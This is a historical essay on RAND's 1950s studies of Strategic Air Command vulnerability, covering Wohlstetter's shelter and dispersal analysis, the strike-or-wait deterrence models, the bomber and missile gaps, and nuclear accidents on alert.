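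Officers responded to these alarms in stages, much as RAND had recommended, taking inexpensive, reversible steps while they looked for confirmation. But R-290 hardly discussed the risk that the other side might see those steps and prepare in turn. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to President Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The National Security Archive quotes an American defense official who could not rule out that a future false alert would set off a chain reaction.

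### Why shelters could work against an inaccurate missile

Early missiles were fast but inaccurate. RAND expected the first Soviet ICBM to carry a one-megaton warhead with a CEP of perhaps 2 nautical miles, but more likely 5 or greater. The inaccuracy hardly mattered against bombers parked in the open, because the blast would disable them from more than 4 nautical miles away. If the bombers were in shelters that could withstand all but much closer explosions, most missiles would land too far away to disable them.

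Wohlstetter and Hoffman used a standard formula for the probability P that one weapon destroys a small target:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)^2)

R is the radius within which the explosion destroys the target. If R equals the CEP, P is one half, because half of the weapons land within that distance. The formula squares the ratio of R to the CEP, so a shelter that halves R cuts a small probability to about a quarter of its value.

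The figures below are this report's illustration, not RAND's results. They use a rounded radius of 4 nautical miles for an unprotected bomber and 1 nautical mile for a bomber in a hypothetical shelter.

| Target | P at a CEP of 5 nautical miles | P at a CEP of 2 nautical miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unprotected bomber (R = 4) | 0.36 | 0.94 |
| Sheltered bomber (R = 1) | 0.03 | 0.16 |

With a CEP of 5 miles, an attacker needs 4 missiles for an 80 percent chance of destroying a particular bomber in the open, and about 58 if the bomber is in the shelter. If the CEP improves to 2 miles, each missile is about six times as likely to destroy the sheltered bomber, though that bomber is still much safer than one in the open.

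The shelters RAND studied were stronger than the one in this example. According to Wohlstetter and Hoffman, a 500-kiloton bomb would destroy an unprotected bomber 17,400 feet away. An underground shelter able to withstand 55 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure reduced that distance to 3,600 feet, and a hypothetical shelter that only the bomb's crater could destroy reduced it to 600 feet. In R-290, RAND estimated that 250 missiles could destroy 80 percent of an unprotected SAC, but that it would take 16,800 if SAC had shelters able to withstand 200 psi. The Soviet Union had far fewer than 250 such missiles in 1961.

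Hardening therefore gave a better return than dispersal. Each additional base made the attacker buy a few more missiles, while shelters could multiply the number he needed at every base. Wohlstetter and Hoffman found that spreading unsheltered aircraft around a single base reduced losses by about a third at best, because one explosion still covered most of the field. Spreading aircraft out became useful once shelters had reduced the destructive radius, and in their tests, dividing the sheltered aircraft into two clusters halved the expected damage again.

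The same reasoning applied to America's own missiles. The Air Force planned to have 120 ICBMs in the early 1960s. RAND calculated that 24 Soviet missiles could be enough to destroy 80 percent of them if they were put in three large complexes without shelters. With 200-psi shelters, the attacker would need 7,600, even before allowing for missiles that failed to launch or broke down in flight.

Shelters could not protect the force against accurate weapons. Wohlstetter and Hoffman estimated that one 25-megaton bomb, dropped by a skilled bomber crew with a CEP of 1,500 feet, would destroy an expected 33 of the 65 aircraft on even their toughest base. They thought missiles would not be that powerful and accurate until about the end of the 1960s. Today's weapons are precise enough to remove much of the advantage that these shelters exploited.

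### Fifty measures for about 5 percent

Sheltering aircraft from missiles and evacuating them before bombers arrived could also interfere with each other. A missile attack might leave the aircraft intact but cover the base with radioactive fallout, which would keep the crews inside until bombers arrived with larger, more accurate bombs. In one test, bombers reached more than a third of the bases before the aircraft could leave. RAND therefore proposed washing fallout off the pavement with a moving film of water and extending the radar line southward, possibly through Mexico, to give crews more time.

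Interactions like this explain why R-290 recommended some fifty measures. They fell into four groups, which would force the enemy to send a larger raid, provide earlier and more reliable warning, speed up SAC's response, and help the surviving bombers recover and strike. Each group covered a weakness in the others. For example, if a very small raid could destroy the force, the warning system might not recognize it in time. Most of the aircraft SAC saved would also be useless if it could not refuel and rearm them elsewhere.

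The whole program would cost $3.4 billion over six years. About half was for the first group, mainly shelters, and another $848 million was for better warning and moving units away from the coasts. RAND compared the program with other ways of spending the same money.

| Use of an additional $3.4 billion | Result in RAND's tests |
|---|---|
| 90 more B-52 bombers and 60 tankers, with no force on alert | The survivors could destroy at most about 8 percent of the Soviet urban targets |
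| Dispersal to 126 bases | Twice as many bombers survive a raid by 300 Bears, but a somewhat stronger attack removes the gain |
| More Talos antiaircraft missiles | They stop nearly all of 500 bombers at medium altitude, but decoys and jamming defeat them, and they cannot stop ICBMs |
| More aircraft kept in the air | The share in the air rises from 4 to 9 percent |
| The recommended program | The survivors could destroy 85 percent of the Soviet urban targets |

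The first and last results assume a joint attack by 250 ICBMs and 300 bombers, followed by further raids. They measure the destruction of Soviet cities, because most Soviet bombers and missiles would have left their bases by the time SAC struck back.

The program's cost was about 5 percent of the nearly $70 billion that the government planned to spend on SAC and its defense over those six years. RAND found that spending about this share on protection was worthwhile at every budget and force size it studied. Assuming a weaker Soviet Union and a more modest goal for retaliation, protection even reduced the total cost, because the Air Force could achieve that goal with fewer bombers. The analysts did not try to say how many bombers the country needed.

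The 5 percent figure depended on the cost of both the aircraft and their shelters. A B-47 shelter was estimated at roughly $1 million, based on designs that nobody had yet tested against large nuclear weapons. The share could have been very different for cheaper assets or more expensive structures.

RAND asked for less than $60 million immediately for work that would take a long time, such as designing and testing shelters, negotiating with Mexico over radar sites, and developing a new engine for the B-47. The Air Force could begin all of it without committing to the rest of the program. Even with a prompt start, RAND expected it to take three years to make SAC substantially safer.

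## Does an exposed force invite surprise attack?

R-290 argued in secret in 1956 that a bomber force that an enemy could destroy on the ground might tempt him to try. Wohlstetter made the argument publicly two years later in "The Delicate Balance of Terror". According to him, Winston Churchill, Henry Kissinger, the leaders of both American political parties and almost everyone who wrote about military affairs believed that two nuclear powers would automatically deter each other. People who held this view often quoted the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had compared the two powers to scorpions in a bottle.

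### From owning weapons to deterring an attack

The argument starts from the second-strike force, the weapons that would survive a first attack, which a competent attacker will make as small as he can. A government considering an attack weighs the retaliation it expects against the dangers of holding back, which might look worse in a bad enough crisis. Wohlstetter concluded that hydrogen bombs on both sides are not enough to keep the peace. A country could lose its power to deter while keeping all its weapons, because its opponent had become better at destroying them.

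Wohlstetter tested the common view on an example from the journalist Richard Rovere. Rovere had written that if the Soviet Union had ten thousand warheads on separate missiles, and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, it would still be madness for the Soviet Union to attack. Wohlstetter replied that Rovere had assumed the ten bombs would reach their targets. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate sites, in shelters that failed only inside a warhead's crater, he put the chance of one of the bombers surviving at about one in a million.

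The essay doesn't give the missiles' accuracy, which strongly affects how many bombers survive. With the 600-foot destructive radius and the formula from RAND's 1954 missile paper, a thousand 500-kiloton missiles with a CEP of 2 nautical miles would leave each bomber about an 18 percent chance of survival. The chance falls to one in a million only if the CEP is 0.7 nautical miles. Wohlstetter must have assumed more accurate missiles, or much larger warheads, than RAND expected the Soviet Union to have at first. Even so, two obsolete bombers facing an alert air defense are a much smaller threat than ten bombs on ten cities.

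### Six hurdles

Surviving the attack is only one of six hurdles that Wohlstetter said a retaliating force must clear. His examples included two missiles then in development, the submarine-launched Polaris and the land-based Minuteman.

| Hurdle | A difficulty that Wohlstetter pointed out |
|---|---|
| Operate for years in peacetime, at a bearable cost and without serious accidents | Moving missiles around Europe by truck would alarm allied governments |
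| Survive the attack | Bombers waiting on the ground may get no warning of missiles fired from the sea |
| Decide to retaliate and transmit the order | The enemy can jam long-distance radio and destroy command centers |
| Reach enemy territory with enough fuel | Most bombers of the early 1960s would need tankers or a stop overseas |
| Get through the enemy's active defenses | Small missiles such as Polaris and Minuteman can carry few decoys |
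| Destroy the target despite shelters and evacuation | Five half-megaton weapons might kill half the people of an unsheltered city of 900,000, but strong shelters would raise the number to about 60 |

A weapon has to clear every hurdle, so the chances of clearing each one multiply. If four weapons in five clear each of the last five hurdles, only about a third clear them all. If no weapon can clear one of the hurdles, success at the others is worthless. A fleet of perfectly hidden submarines cannot retaliate if no order to fire reaches it.

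Money spent on one hurdle also leaves less for the others. A country that spends heavily to make each bomber hard to destroy can afford fewer bombers, and a small raid suffers more at the fifth hurdle because the defenders can concentrate on it. For this reason Wohlstetter distrusted single remedies. Congressional testimony from 1956, for example, showed that each SAC bomber flew about 31 hours a month, or 4 percent of the time, and some of those in the air carried no bombs. Many people nevertheless believed that a third of the bombers were always in the air and ready to fight.

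Wohlstetter and Rowen (1959), in *Objectives of the United States Military Posture*, called the third hurdle the least understood. A government cannot keep moving the way aircraft and submarines can. They calculated that if each substitute for the president flew 73 hours a month, the country would need about ten to keep one airborne at all times. The government also could not tell crews to attack whenever they lost contact with headquarters, because a broken radio might then start a war.

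### A $16 million missile against a $500 million squadron

Wohlstetter compared costs to show why spreading bombers over more bases would not be enough. A Soviet ICBM costing perhaps $16 million could destroy an unprotected squadron of heavy bombers worth about half a billion dollars, a ratio of about 31 to 1. After allowing for missiles that failed or missed, he put the attacker's advantage at ten to one or better, which implies that the attacker would need about three missiles per squadron.

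Suppose the Air Force divides that squadron between two bases. The attacker now needs six missiles, costing $96 million in total, and still destroys assets worth about five times what he spends. The two sides break even only when the squadron occupies about ten bases, and that excludes the cost of building and running the other nine. Wohlstetter therefore thought dispersal was necessary but not enough, since a defender who relied on it alone would be buying bases while the attacker bought cheaper missiles.

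The ratio describes a spending contest and does not give anyone a reason to start a war. Destroying half a billion dollars' worth of bombers helps an attacker only if it reduces the retaliation to a level he can accept.

Some officers thought that distance between the bases would help even if numbers did not. Major General Dale Smith, who commanded an air division on Okinawa, argued that an attacker could not hit both Okinawa and California without giving warning. Hitting one first would warn the other. If the attacker timed his missiles to land at the same moment, the Americans would detect those bound for California and strike the launch sites before he fired at Okinawa.

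Wohlstetter worked through the timing in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* (1960). A missile on a low path from Vladivostok would take about 24 minutes to reach the San Francisco area, and a radar in Alaska would detect it after 11. The attacker would fire at Okinawa three minutes later. In those three minutes the Americans would have to recognize the attack, decide on nuclear war, send the order, launch from Okinawa and hit Vladivostok. If the California-bound missile came from Anadyr, in the far northeast of Siberia, they would have two minutes. Dispersed bases need to be far enough apart that one explosion can't reach two of them, but putting an ocean between them adds very little protection against missiles.

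### When striking looks safer than waiting

Wohlstetter used the analogy of "the old-fashioned Western gun duel" to explain why a country might want to attack first. When two countries can each destroy the other's forces by striking first, each has reason to strike because the one that waits may not get the chance.

A simple model makes the comparison exact. Let W be the loss a government expects if its rival strikes first, S the loss it expects from retaliation if it strikes first itself, and p the chance that the rival will strike. Waiting costs pW on average, and striking costs S. Striking therefore looks better when

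p > S/W

Suppose W is 100. If the rival's force is exposed, little of it will survive to retaliate, and S might be 10. Striking then looks better once the government puts the chance of being attacked above 0.1. If the rival has protected its force, S might be 80, and the threshold would be 0.8. A country that protects its bombers therefore makes its opponent less likely to attack out of suspicion or error.

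Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, set out a fuller version of this calculation in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), partly to formalize Wohlstetter's essay. He called the threshold the "critical risk". His version also includes the loss, L, that a government expects if it waits and no attack comes, for instance because it is losing a smaller war. The threshold becomes (S − L)/(W − L).

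| Illustrative case | S | W | L | Striking looks better when p exceeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposed rival | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Protected rival | 80 | 100 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exposed rival that adds unprotected missiles near the border | 12 | 150 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Protected rival, peace going badly | 80 | 100 | 50 | 0.60 |
| Exposed rival, peace going slightly badly | 10 | 100 | 10 | 0 |

In the first row, the government sees no chance of being attacked and loses nothing by waiting, so even a retaliation of 10 deters it. In this model, an exposed force invites attack only when the other side also fears attack or is losing something it cannot bear to lose. The last row shows how little that might take. Wohlstetter made the same point when he called deterrence "a matter of comparative risks".

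The third row represents Thor and Jupiter, the intermediate-range missiles that the United States was about to place in Europe. They would stand in the open, and the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive power against nearby bases as at intercontinental range. Few would survive a surprise attack, so they would add almost nothing to S. But they could do great damage if the United States fired first, which would raise W. Wohlstetter thought such weapons would tend to provoke a war if there were no protected force behind them. Ellsberg added that they would make an American first strike more attractive, so Soviet leaders might also raise their estimate of p. He preferred measures that helped the force survive without making it much better at striking first, such as putting missiles in submarines or hardened sites.

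The model allows only two choices, although a frightened government could also put its forces on alert, move them or negotiate. It treats S as known, but a leader ordering an untried attack could not be sure how well it would work. It also ignores any reluctance to start a nuclear war beyond the fear of retaliation. Ellsberg noted that deterrence might fail even if American analysts had calculated that waiting was the better choice, because their estimates were wrong, circumstances had changed, or a subordinate had acted without orders. He thought a wide margin between the two choices would make each of these failures less likely.

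### How each side's fear feeds the other's

The model also treats p as fixed, although the chance that a rival will strike depends on what the rival fears. The economist Thomas Schelling took up this problem at RAND in the same year as Wohlstetter's essay, in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958). The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980), first published in 1960. The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to shoot, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

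Schelling found that such fears need not build on each other when both opponents are calculating. He gave each side a value of 1 for peace, 0 if both attacked, 0.5 for carrying out a surprise attack and −0.5 for suffering one. He then supposed that each side had some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and that both knew the chances. With a chance of 0.2 on each side, waiting was worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both waited. With a chance of 0.8, waiting was worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attacked. The tipping point was 0.5. Below it, fear did not spiral, because each side could see that the other had too little reason to attack.

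Fear builds up if people shoot because they are nervous, since one person's nervousness alarms the other. It can also build up between calm governments that rely on imperfect warning systems. A commander who wants to miss fewer real attacks has to act on weaker evidence, and so accepts a greater risk of attacking on a false alarm. His opponent sees that risk and makes his own warning system more sensitive, which gives the first commander a reason to act on still weaker evidence. Depending on how strongly each side reacts, the danger either levels off at a higher level or keeps growing.

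Both sides would be safer if they agreed to wait for better evidence, but Schelling pointed out that neither can inspect a decision the other will make in a future emergency. He suggested working on things they could observe. A country might gain by visibly limiting its own capacity for surprise, or even by paying to improve its enemy's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful business partners who put separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

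In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) applied the idea to accidents. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen is dangerous only if someone believes he must act before he can find out what it is. Bombers that are always in the air may crash more often than bombers on the ground, but they let a government take a few minutes to check. Its opponent knows this and can be calmer too. In the strike-or-wait model, protection therefore raises S and can lower p on both sides.

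Greater alertness, dispersal and mobility made a deliberate attack less attractive, but Wohlstetter warned that they would also make an unintended war more likely, though to a smaller extent. Nuclear weapons would be in more places and in the hands of more people, with less time to decide whether to use them.

### Soviet intentions

All this assumes that the Soviet government might consider an attack. Two of the people Wohlstetter criticized saw little need to worry about that. Patrick Blackett, a British physicist and Nobel laureate who had done military research during the war, thought strategic air power might already have abolished global war, and asked how little effort would keep it abolished. George Kennan, the American diplomat and historian, called American concern about surprise attack obsessive.

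Wohlstetter answered Blackett on technical grounds. In his 1956 book, Blackett had thought it unlikely that anyone could make a hydrogen bomb small enough for an intercontinental missile. By 1958 it was public knowledge that such missiles would carry hydrogen warheads, and Blackett's calculations about attacks on bomber bases no longer held. This was a fair correction of Blackett's view of what the Soviet Union could do, but it didn't address Kennan's remark about what Soviet leaders were likely to want.

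Wohlstetter and Rowen dealt with intentions more directly the next year. They were replying to analysts, among them Raymond Garthoff, an American specialist on Soviet strategy, who believed that Soviet doctrine ruled out preventive war. These analysts held that Soviet leaders rejected "adventurism" and that a surprise attack on the United States would be adventurist. Wohlstetter and Rowen noted that calling the attack adventurist assumed the United States would devastate the Soviet Union in return. Whether it could still do so after being attacked was the point in dispute, so the argument was circular. Evidence that Soviet leaders would not attack a well-protected opponent did not establish whether they would attack an exposed one.

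They also thought it naive to rely on published Soviet texts, since no government would announce that it was planning a preventive war. They objected to any prediction of Soviet behavior that did not specify what else Soviet leaders would be facing at the time.

The charge of circularity is a good one, but it only removes a reason for confidence and does not show that the Soviet Union would have attacked. A government may avoid war for reasons that have nothing to do with the other side's bombers. Wohlstetter noted that the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and had recovered extremely well, and he took this as a sign that its leaders might accept heavy losses again. But the war could just as easily have made them determined to avoid such losses.

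### How much retaliation is enough?

Supporters of "minimum deterrence" accepted that some weapons had to survive but thought a few would be enough. They included P. H. Backus, who wrote in a naval journal, and George Rathjens, who estimated that a force able to deliver a hundred or so missiles would cost at most one or two billion dollars a year. Wohlstetter and Rowen calculated that the damage these writers had in mind would kill roughly ten million Soviet people.

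They replied that ten million deaths might be too few in a crisis. Soviet leaders might believe that the United States was about to strike first and kill 150 million of their people. Measured in millions of deaths, S is then 10 and W is 150, and striking looks better once p exceeds about 0.07. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the Soviet Union to expect "many times ten million" deaths and an economic setback lasting at least a generation.

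They also doubted that a small force could deliver even the lower figure. Many supporters of minimum deterrence relied on keeping the weapons moving so that the enemy would not know where to aim. But in the mobile systems proposed up to then, from 40 to more than 90 percent of the aircraft or vessels would be stationary for maintenance at any time. An enemy could also concentrate on hunting the few that were moving.

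The two sides disagreed about what to do if deterrence failed. Wohlstetter and Rowen wanted the United States to be able to destroy Soviet bombers and missiles on their bases and to protect its own population. In one war they simulated for 1963, such measures reduced American deaths from 160 million to about 60 million, and fallout shelters reduced them further to about 30 million. Supporters of minimum deterrence thought these preparations were provocative, and the strike-or-wait model partly supports their view. A country that can destroy enemy forces and shelter its own people has less to fear from starting a war, so its rival has more reason to expect an attack.

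Wohlstetter and Rowen conceded the point but judged the added danger tolerable. They thought a determined Soviet Union could protect enough of its forces to kill 40 or 50 million Americans even if the United States struck first, and that no American government would accept that lightly. But this argument would be less reassuring the better the American preparations worked. Paul Warnke, who had directed arms control under President Carter, was harsher. Zarate and Sokolski quote him as saying in 1987 that Wohlstetter "believes in learning how to fight with nuclear weapons".

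In 1969 McGeorge Bundy, who had been national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, went further than the supporters of minimum deterrence. He argued that real political leaders, unlike those in strategists' calculations, would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of their cities as a catastrophe. If so, even a small chance of retaliation should deter them from attacking.

In the model, whether this is true depends on how likely leaders think an attack on their country is. Suppose retaliation has only a 10 percent chance of arriving but would be as terrible as being struck first. S is then a tenth of W, and the threshold is 0.1. In ordinary times, when leaders consider an attack very unlikely, Bundy is right that a 10 percent chance of retaliation is enough. It may not be enough if they think the other side is as likely as not to strike within hours. Even then, a leader might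 refuse to start a certain war to avoid a probable one, which would support Bundy.

RAND could estimate how many bombers would survive an attack and use that to approximate S. The dispute with Bundy and Kennan is mainly about p, how likely Soviet leaders thought an American attack was, and L, how much they stood to lose by waiting. Wohlstetter could only support his view of p and L with possible situations, such as a disastrous defeat in a smaller war or a revolt in Eastern Europe that threatened to spread to the Soviet Union.

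## Was the Soviet threat real, and did the studies change policy?

In the mid-1950s the Soviet Union had enough bombs and medium bombers to carry out the attacks in the 1954 study. It never had the long-range bombers that R-290 assumed for 1961, and it had only a few of the missiles. SAC changed how it based and protected its force, but it followed only some of RAND's advice and would probably have made some of the changes anyway.

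### Assumed and actual forces

| Soviet force | RAND's assumption | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bombs, 1956 | 30 or 120 used against SAC | About 400 in the stockpile |
| Tu-4 medium bombers, mid-1950s | 200 or 400 sent against SAC | More than 800 built |
| Heavy bombers, 1961 | 300 Bears, or 500 Bears and Bisons together | About 100 Bears in service, and fewer than 100 Bisons ever built |
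| ICBMs, 1961 | 250 | At most four launchers in the field, and a few at the test range |

The 1954 comparison assumed only modest Soviet capabilities. In a 1968 letter to the historian Michael Howard, which Zarate and Sokolski reprint, Wohlstetter recalled that American intelligence had expected about 400 Soviet bombs. The nuclear-weapons researchers Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen later arrived at a similar figure for 1956. The Tu-4, a copy of the American B-29, could reach SAC's overseas bases and return home.

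Attacks on the United States itself were harder. In one hypothetical 1956 attack that RAND studied for R-290, 148 bombers flew one-way missions and destroyed 95 percent of the American aircraft. About two-thirds were Tu-4s, and none needed aerial refueling. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history of American intelligence on Soviet forces, calls such missions suicidal. RAND thought most crews could escape to Mexico or waiting submarines, and pointed out that the raid used only a fifth of the estimated Soviet bomber force. The remaining third of the raid is more doubtful, because it required about 50 Bears and Bisons, the two Soviet heavy bombers, and the Bear had first appeared in public only in July 1955.

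There is strong evidence for RAND's separate claim that the assumed forces could have destroyed the bases. Wohlstetter's letter describes bases holding up to 120 bombers and tankers, many partly dismantled for maintenance, with very few ready to fly in the first six hours after a warning. RAND could check these facts without knowing anything about Soviet forces. R-290 also cites studies that had found SAC vulnerable, including some by the Air Defense Command and the Air Force's own operations analysts.

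### The bomber gap

The "bomber gap" was the belief that the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. It grew largely out of an air display in 1955. According to the CIA history, the same ten Bison bombers apparently flew past the reviewing stand more than once, in different formations, so observers counted at least 20. Since some aircraft are always under repair, analysts reasoned that the Soviet Union might have 40. The display of three Bears that July suggested that a second type of bomber was also entering production.

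American estimates of the Soviet bomber force rose quickly and then fell sharply. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster* compared two of them for the White House. In 1957 the intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers in 1959. A year later they expected 100 to 150. American U-2 spy planes had photographed nine long-range bomber bases in July 1956, and the pictures showed no Bison heavy bombers at any of them, but few officials could see the pictures. R-290, published two months after those flights, considered hypothetical attacks by 300 and 500 heavy bombers.

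Soviet leaders were less interested in heavy bombers than American analysts had expected. They were never satisfied with the Bison, and by the late 1950s they had decided to concentrate on missiles. The United States had responded to the supposed bomber gap by ordering more B-52s. Wohlstetter thought this was the wrong response even if the gap was real, because it did nothing to protect the bombers.

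### The missile gap

RAND's forecast of when the Soviet Union could build an ICBM was good. In 1954 Wohlstetter and Hoffman thought one might be feasible by the end of the decade, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1957. After the Soviet satellite Sputnik went into orbit that October, many Americans wrongly expected a "missile gap", a period in the early 1960s when the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States.

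Few facts were available to correct this. In June 1961 the CIA (1961) explained that large missiles were new to both countries, so American experience was a poor guide to how quickly the Soviet Union could deploy them. That September, new intelligence sharply reduced the national estimate, printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, to between 10 and 25 Soviet ICBM launchers able to reach the United States. Air Force intelligence dissented, putting the number at about 50 and expecting 250 by mid-1963. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection by Bird, recounts that President Kennedy now had estimates showing that the missile gap was a myth.

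Even 10 was probably too high. By 1963 American intelligence had concluded that the Soviet Union had deployed its first type of ICBM on only four launchers at one complex, according to a later estimate published by the State Department. RussianSpaceWeb, a history site, dates the first three launch pads at Plesetsk, in northern Russia, to December 1959, February 1960 and July 1961.

The damage R-290 predicted depended heavily on the number of Soviet missiles. It estimated that 250 missiles would damage about 70 percent of SAC's bombers and tankers, assuming that a little under half of the missiles would work and that each one arriving would have a 40 percent chance of damaging the aircraft on its base. Under the same assumptions, if the Soviet Union had fired 25 missiles and 12 had arrived, each at a different base, they would have damaged the aircraft on about 5 of the 55 bases that SAC planned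 to have. Wohlstetter later noted that President Eisenhower had credited Soviet missiles with an accuracy of about a mile, much better than RAND had assumed. At that accuracy, nearly every arriving missile would have disabled its base, but 43 of the 55 bases would still have escaped.

It is harder to say whether Soviet leaders would have attacked if they had been able to, and the small number of ICBMs they had in 1961 reveals little about this. They also had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of Western Europe, which could suggest that they cared more about a war in Europe than about destroying SAC. But according to the 1961 estimate, they had few ICBMs because the first model was too cumbersome to deploy widely and they preferred to wait for a better one, and they still wanted several hundred.

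### What SAC changed

Wohlstetter's team briefed the results of the first study more than 90 times. In 1953 an Air Staff committee, with officers from plans, logistics and operations, spent months checking the data and reasoning. It reported in September, and the Air Force leadership accepted the main recommendations soon afterward, as the political scientist Bruce L. R. Smith describes in *The RAND Corporation* (1966).

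SAC kept most of its bombers in the United States and used many overseas fields for refueling, as RAND had recommended. But from 1957 it also kept small numbers of B-47s on alert at bases in Morocco, Spain and England, within easy reach of Soviet medium-range weapons.

At home, SAC planned to expand from 29 bases in 1956 to 55 in 1962. It stored bombs at the bases, so crews no longer had to collect them from distant depots. By 1960 it had a third of its bombers on ground alert, with crews living near their aircraft and ready to take off within about 15 minutes. It also adopted the fail-safe procedure.

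SAC never built the bomber blast shelters that were central to R-290. It relied instead on warning and quick takeoffs. RAND had thought this unrealistic, but the Air Force's judgment held up better, because the new radars gave SAC roughly the time it needed.

From 1961, after several years of trials, SAC also kept about a dozen nuclear-armed B-52s in the air at all times. Missiles gradually took over much of the bombers' role as the force that could survive an attack. The first submarine carrying Polaris missiles went on patrol in November 1960. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2009) notes that early ICBMs stood above ground, where they were highly vulnerable, and that later ones went into hardened underground silos. The first Minuteman missiles in silos were ready in late 1962.

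### How much did RAND cause?

Wohlstetter believed the study had changed minds. He wrote that the officers who reviewed it were "by no means eager to accept these painful conclusions" and would never have accepted them from an argument without data. Smith's history also presents the study as expert advice that changed policy. Fred Kaplan, a journalist who interviewed many of the participants for *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983), gives more weight to SAC's resistance.

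RAND veterans disagree about the timing. In a 1996 anniversary collection from RAND, James Digby, who had worked on its air-defense studies, recalled that the Air Force resisted Wohlstetter's recommendations at first and heeded them around 1960, when Henry Rowen argued for moving the Atlas missile from an above-ground launcher to an underground silo. Vick and Ashby give RAND more credit, concluding that at critical moments it recognized threats to air bases well before the Air Force did.

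Wohlstetter and his colleagues noted in April 1954 that the Air Force was already moving toward the system they preferred. RAND may have been recommending something the Air Force would have done anyway. But the Air Force had been hearing RAND's briefings for a year by then, so the briefings could equally have prompted the move.

Other changes pushed in the same direction. The B-52, which entered service in 1955, had a much longer range than the B-47 and depended less on overseas bases. Jet tankers made aerial refueling faster. The Navy had its own reasons to want missiles on submarines. These changes would have brought many bombers home and spread the nuclear force across different kinds of weapons even if RAND had never studied the question.

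RAND's influence is easiest to see in particular decisions, such as the fail-safe procedure and the Atlas silos, and in the way officials came to discuss the problem. The general movement of bombers back to the United States is weaker evidence, because it had many other causes. RAND's influence also grew when Robert McNamara, who became secretary of defense in 1961, brought three of its people into his department: Charles Hitch, Rowen and the economist Alain Enthoven.

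### SAC's alternative was to strike first

SAC's other answer to the danger to its bases was to attack before Soviet bombers took off. Carl Builder, a RAND defense analyst, wrote in the RAND collection that Air Force planners had implicitly assumed they would get enough warning to launch first. On that assumption, the bases did not have to survive an attack, and the best place for a bomber was wherever it could strike most effectively. This helps explain why the planners asked RAND where to put bases rather than how to protect them.

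The strongest evidence concerns General Curtis LeMay, who commanded SAC from 1948 to 1957. The historian David Alan Rosenberg published a Navy officer's notes of a March 1954 SAC briefing. According to the notes, LeMay said he was not advocating preventive war but believed the United States would not hesitate to strike first if an enemy pushed it far enough into a corner.

Kaplan reports a blunter statement from 1957. Robert Sprague, an industrialist who advised the government on defense, recalled LeMay telling him that he would destroy Soviet bombers on the ground if he saw them gathering for an attack. When Sprague objected that this was not national policy, LeMay answered that it was his policy. The story comes from one man's memory many years later, so the exact words are uncertain, but it is consistent with the notes from 1954 and with Builder's account of SAC's planning. In *History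 and Strategy* (1991), the historian Marc Trachtenberg found that American leaders outside SAC also took the idea of striking first seriously in the 1950s.

RAND argued against depending on striking first. A president would need time to consult before starting a nuclear war, and each additional person consulted made a leak more likely. SAC would have to survive while the government decided, so even a country that planned to strike first needed to protect its bombers. R-290 added that the Soviet Union could protect its own force, in which case the United States could not be sure of destroying it.

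This last argument concerned something the Soviet Union could do but had not done in the 1950s. Wohlstetter wrote in 1968 that Soviet forces had been even more concentrated and vulnerable than SAC, and that neither side could have counted on retaliating after an attack. LeMay's plan might therefore have worked, at least against the bombers that could reach the United States. But it required him to recognize Soviet preparations correctly, and a false alarm would have started a war. The plan also gave a frightened Soviet government a good reason to strike first.

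### Accidents on alert

Keeping more weapons ready to use led to more accidents. In January 1958 a B-47 carrying a nuclear bomb caught fire on the runway at Sidi Slimane, Morocco, during an alert exercise, contaminating the area around the wreck. In March another B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb near Florence, South Carolina. Its conventional explosives went off, injuring several people and wrecking a house. Wohlstetter mentioned both accidents in his essay that year and warned that "they are just the beginning".

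The worst accidents came from the airborne alert. On January 17, 1966, a B-52 collided with its tanker while refueling over the Spanish coast near Palomares, killing seven airmen. Four hydrogen bombs fell. The conventional explosives in two of them detonated on the ground and scattered plutonium over the fields, and the Navy took nearly three months to recover a third from the sea. McNamara cut back the flights. On January 21, 1968, another B-52 caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland, killing one crew member. The explosives in its four bombs detonated and spread plutonium over the ice. SAC then stopped routine flights with nuclear weapons on board.

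Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but the one at Thule could have caused a dangerous misunderstanding. The B-52's crew was there to watch the missile-warning radar, so that SAC could tell a broken communications line from an attack. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that a crash onto the radar site could have cut off contact with both the radar and the aircraft at the same moment. This would have looked to officers in the United States much like the start of a war.

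These accidents are a fair objection to protecting bombers by keeping them in the air, but a weaker objection to RAND's program. R-290 had rejected keeping more aircraft in the air as a poor use of the money. Shelters would have protected parked bombers without any additional flying. RAND did support ground alert and storing bombs at more bases, and both carried smaller risks of the same kind.

### A sound comparison with the wrong date

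The 1954 study's preferred system was the cheapest under both attacks RAND tested, and a Soviet stockpile of about 400 bombs made both attacks possible. Historians' revised estimates of Soviet bomber and missile forces do not change that result.

The urgency of R-290 depended much more on the estimate of Soviet forces. RAND wrote that its schedule, if anything, "moves toward safety at too moderate a pace", because it expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of heavy bombers and ICBMs by 1961. According to a later State Department estimate, the Soviet Union had only 105 to 120 operational ICBMs in October 1963. The United States had several more years than RAND thought.

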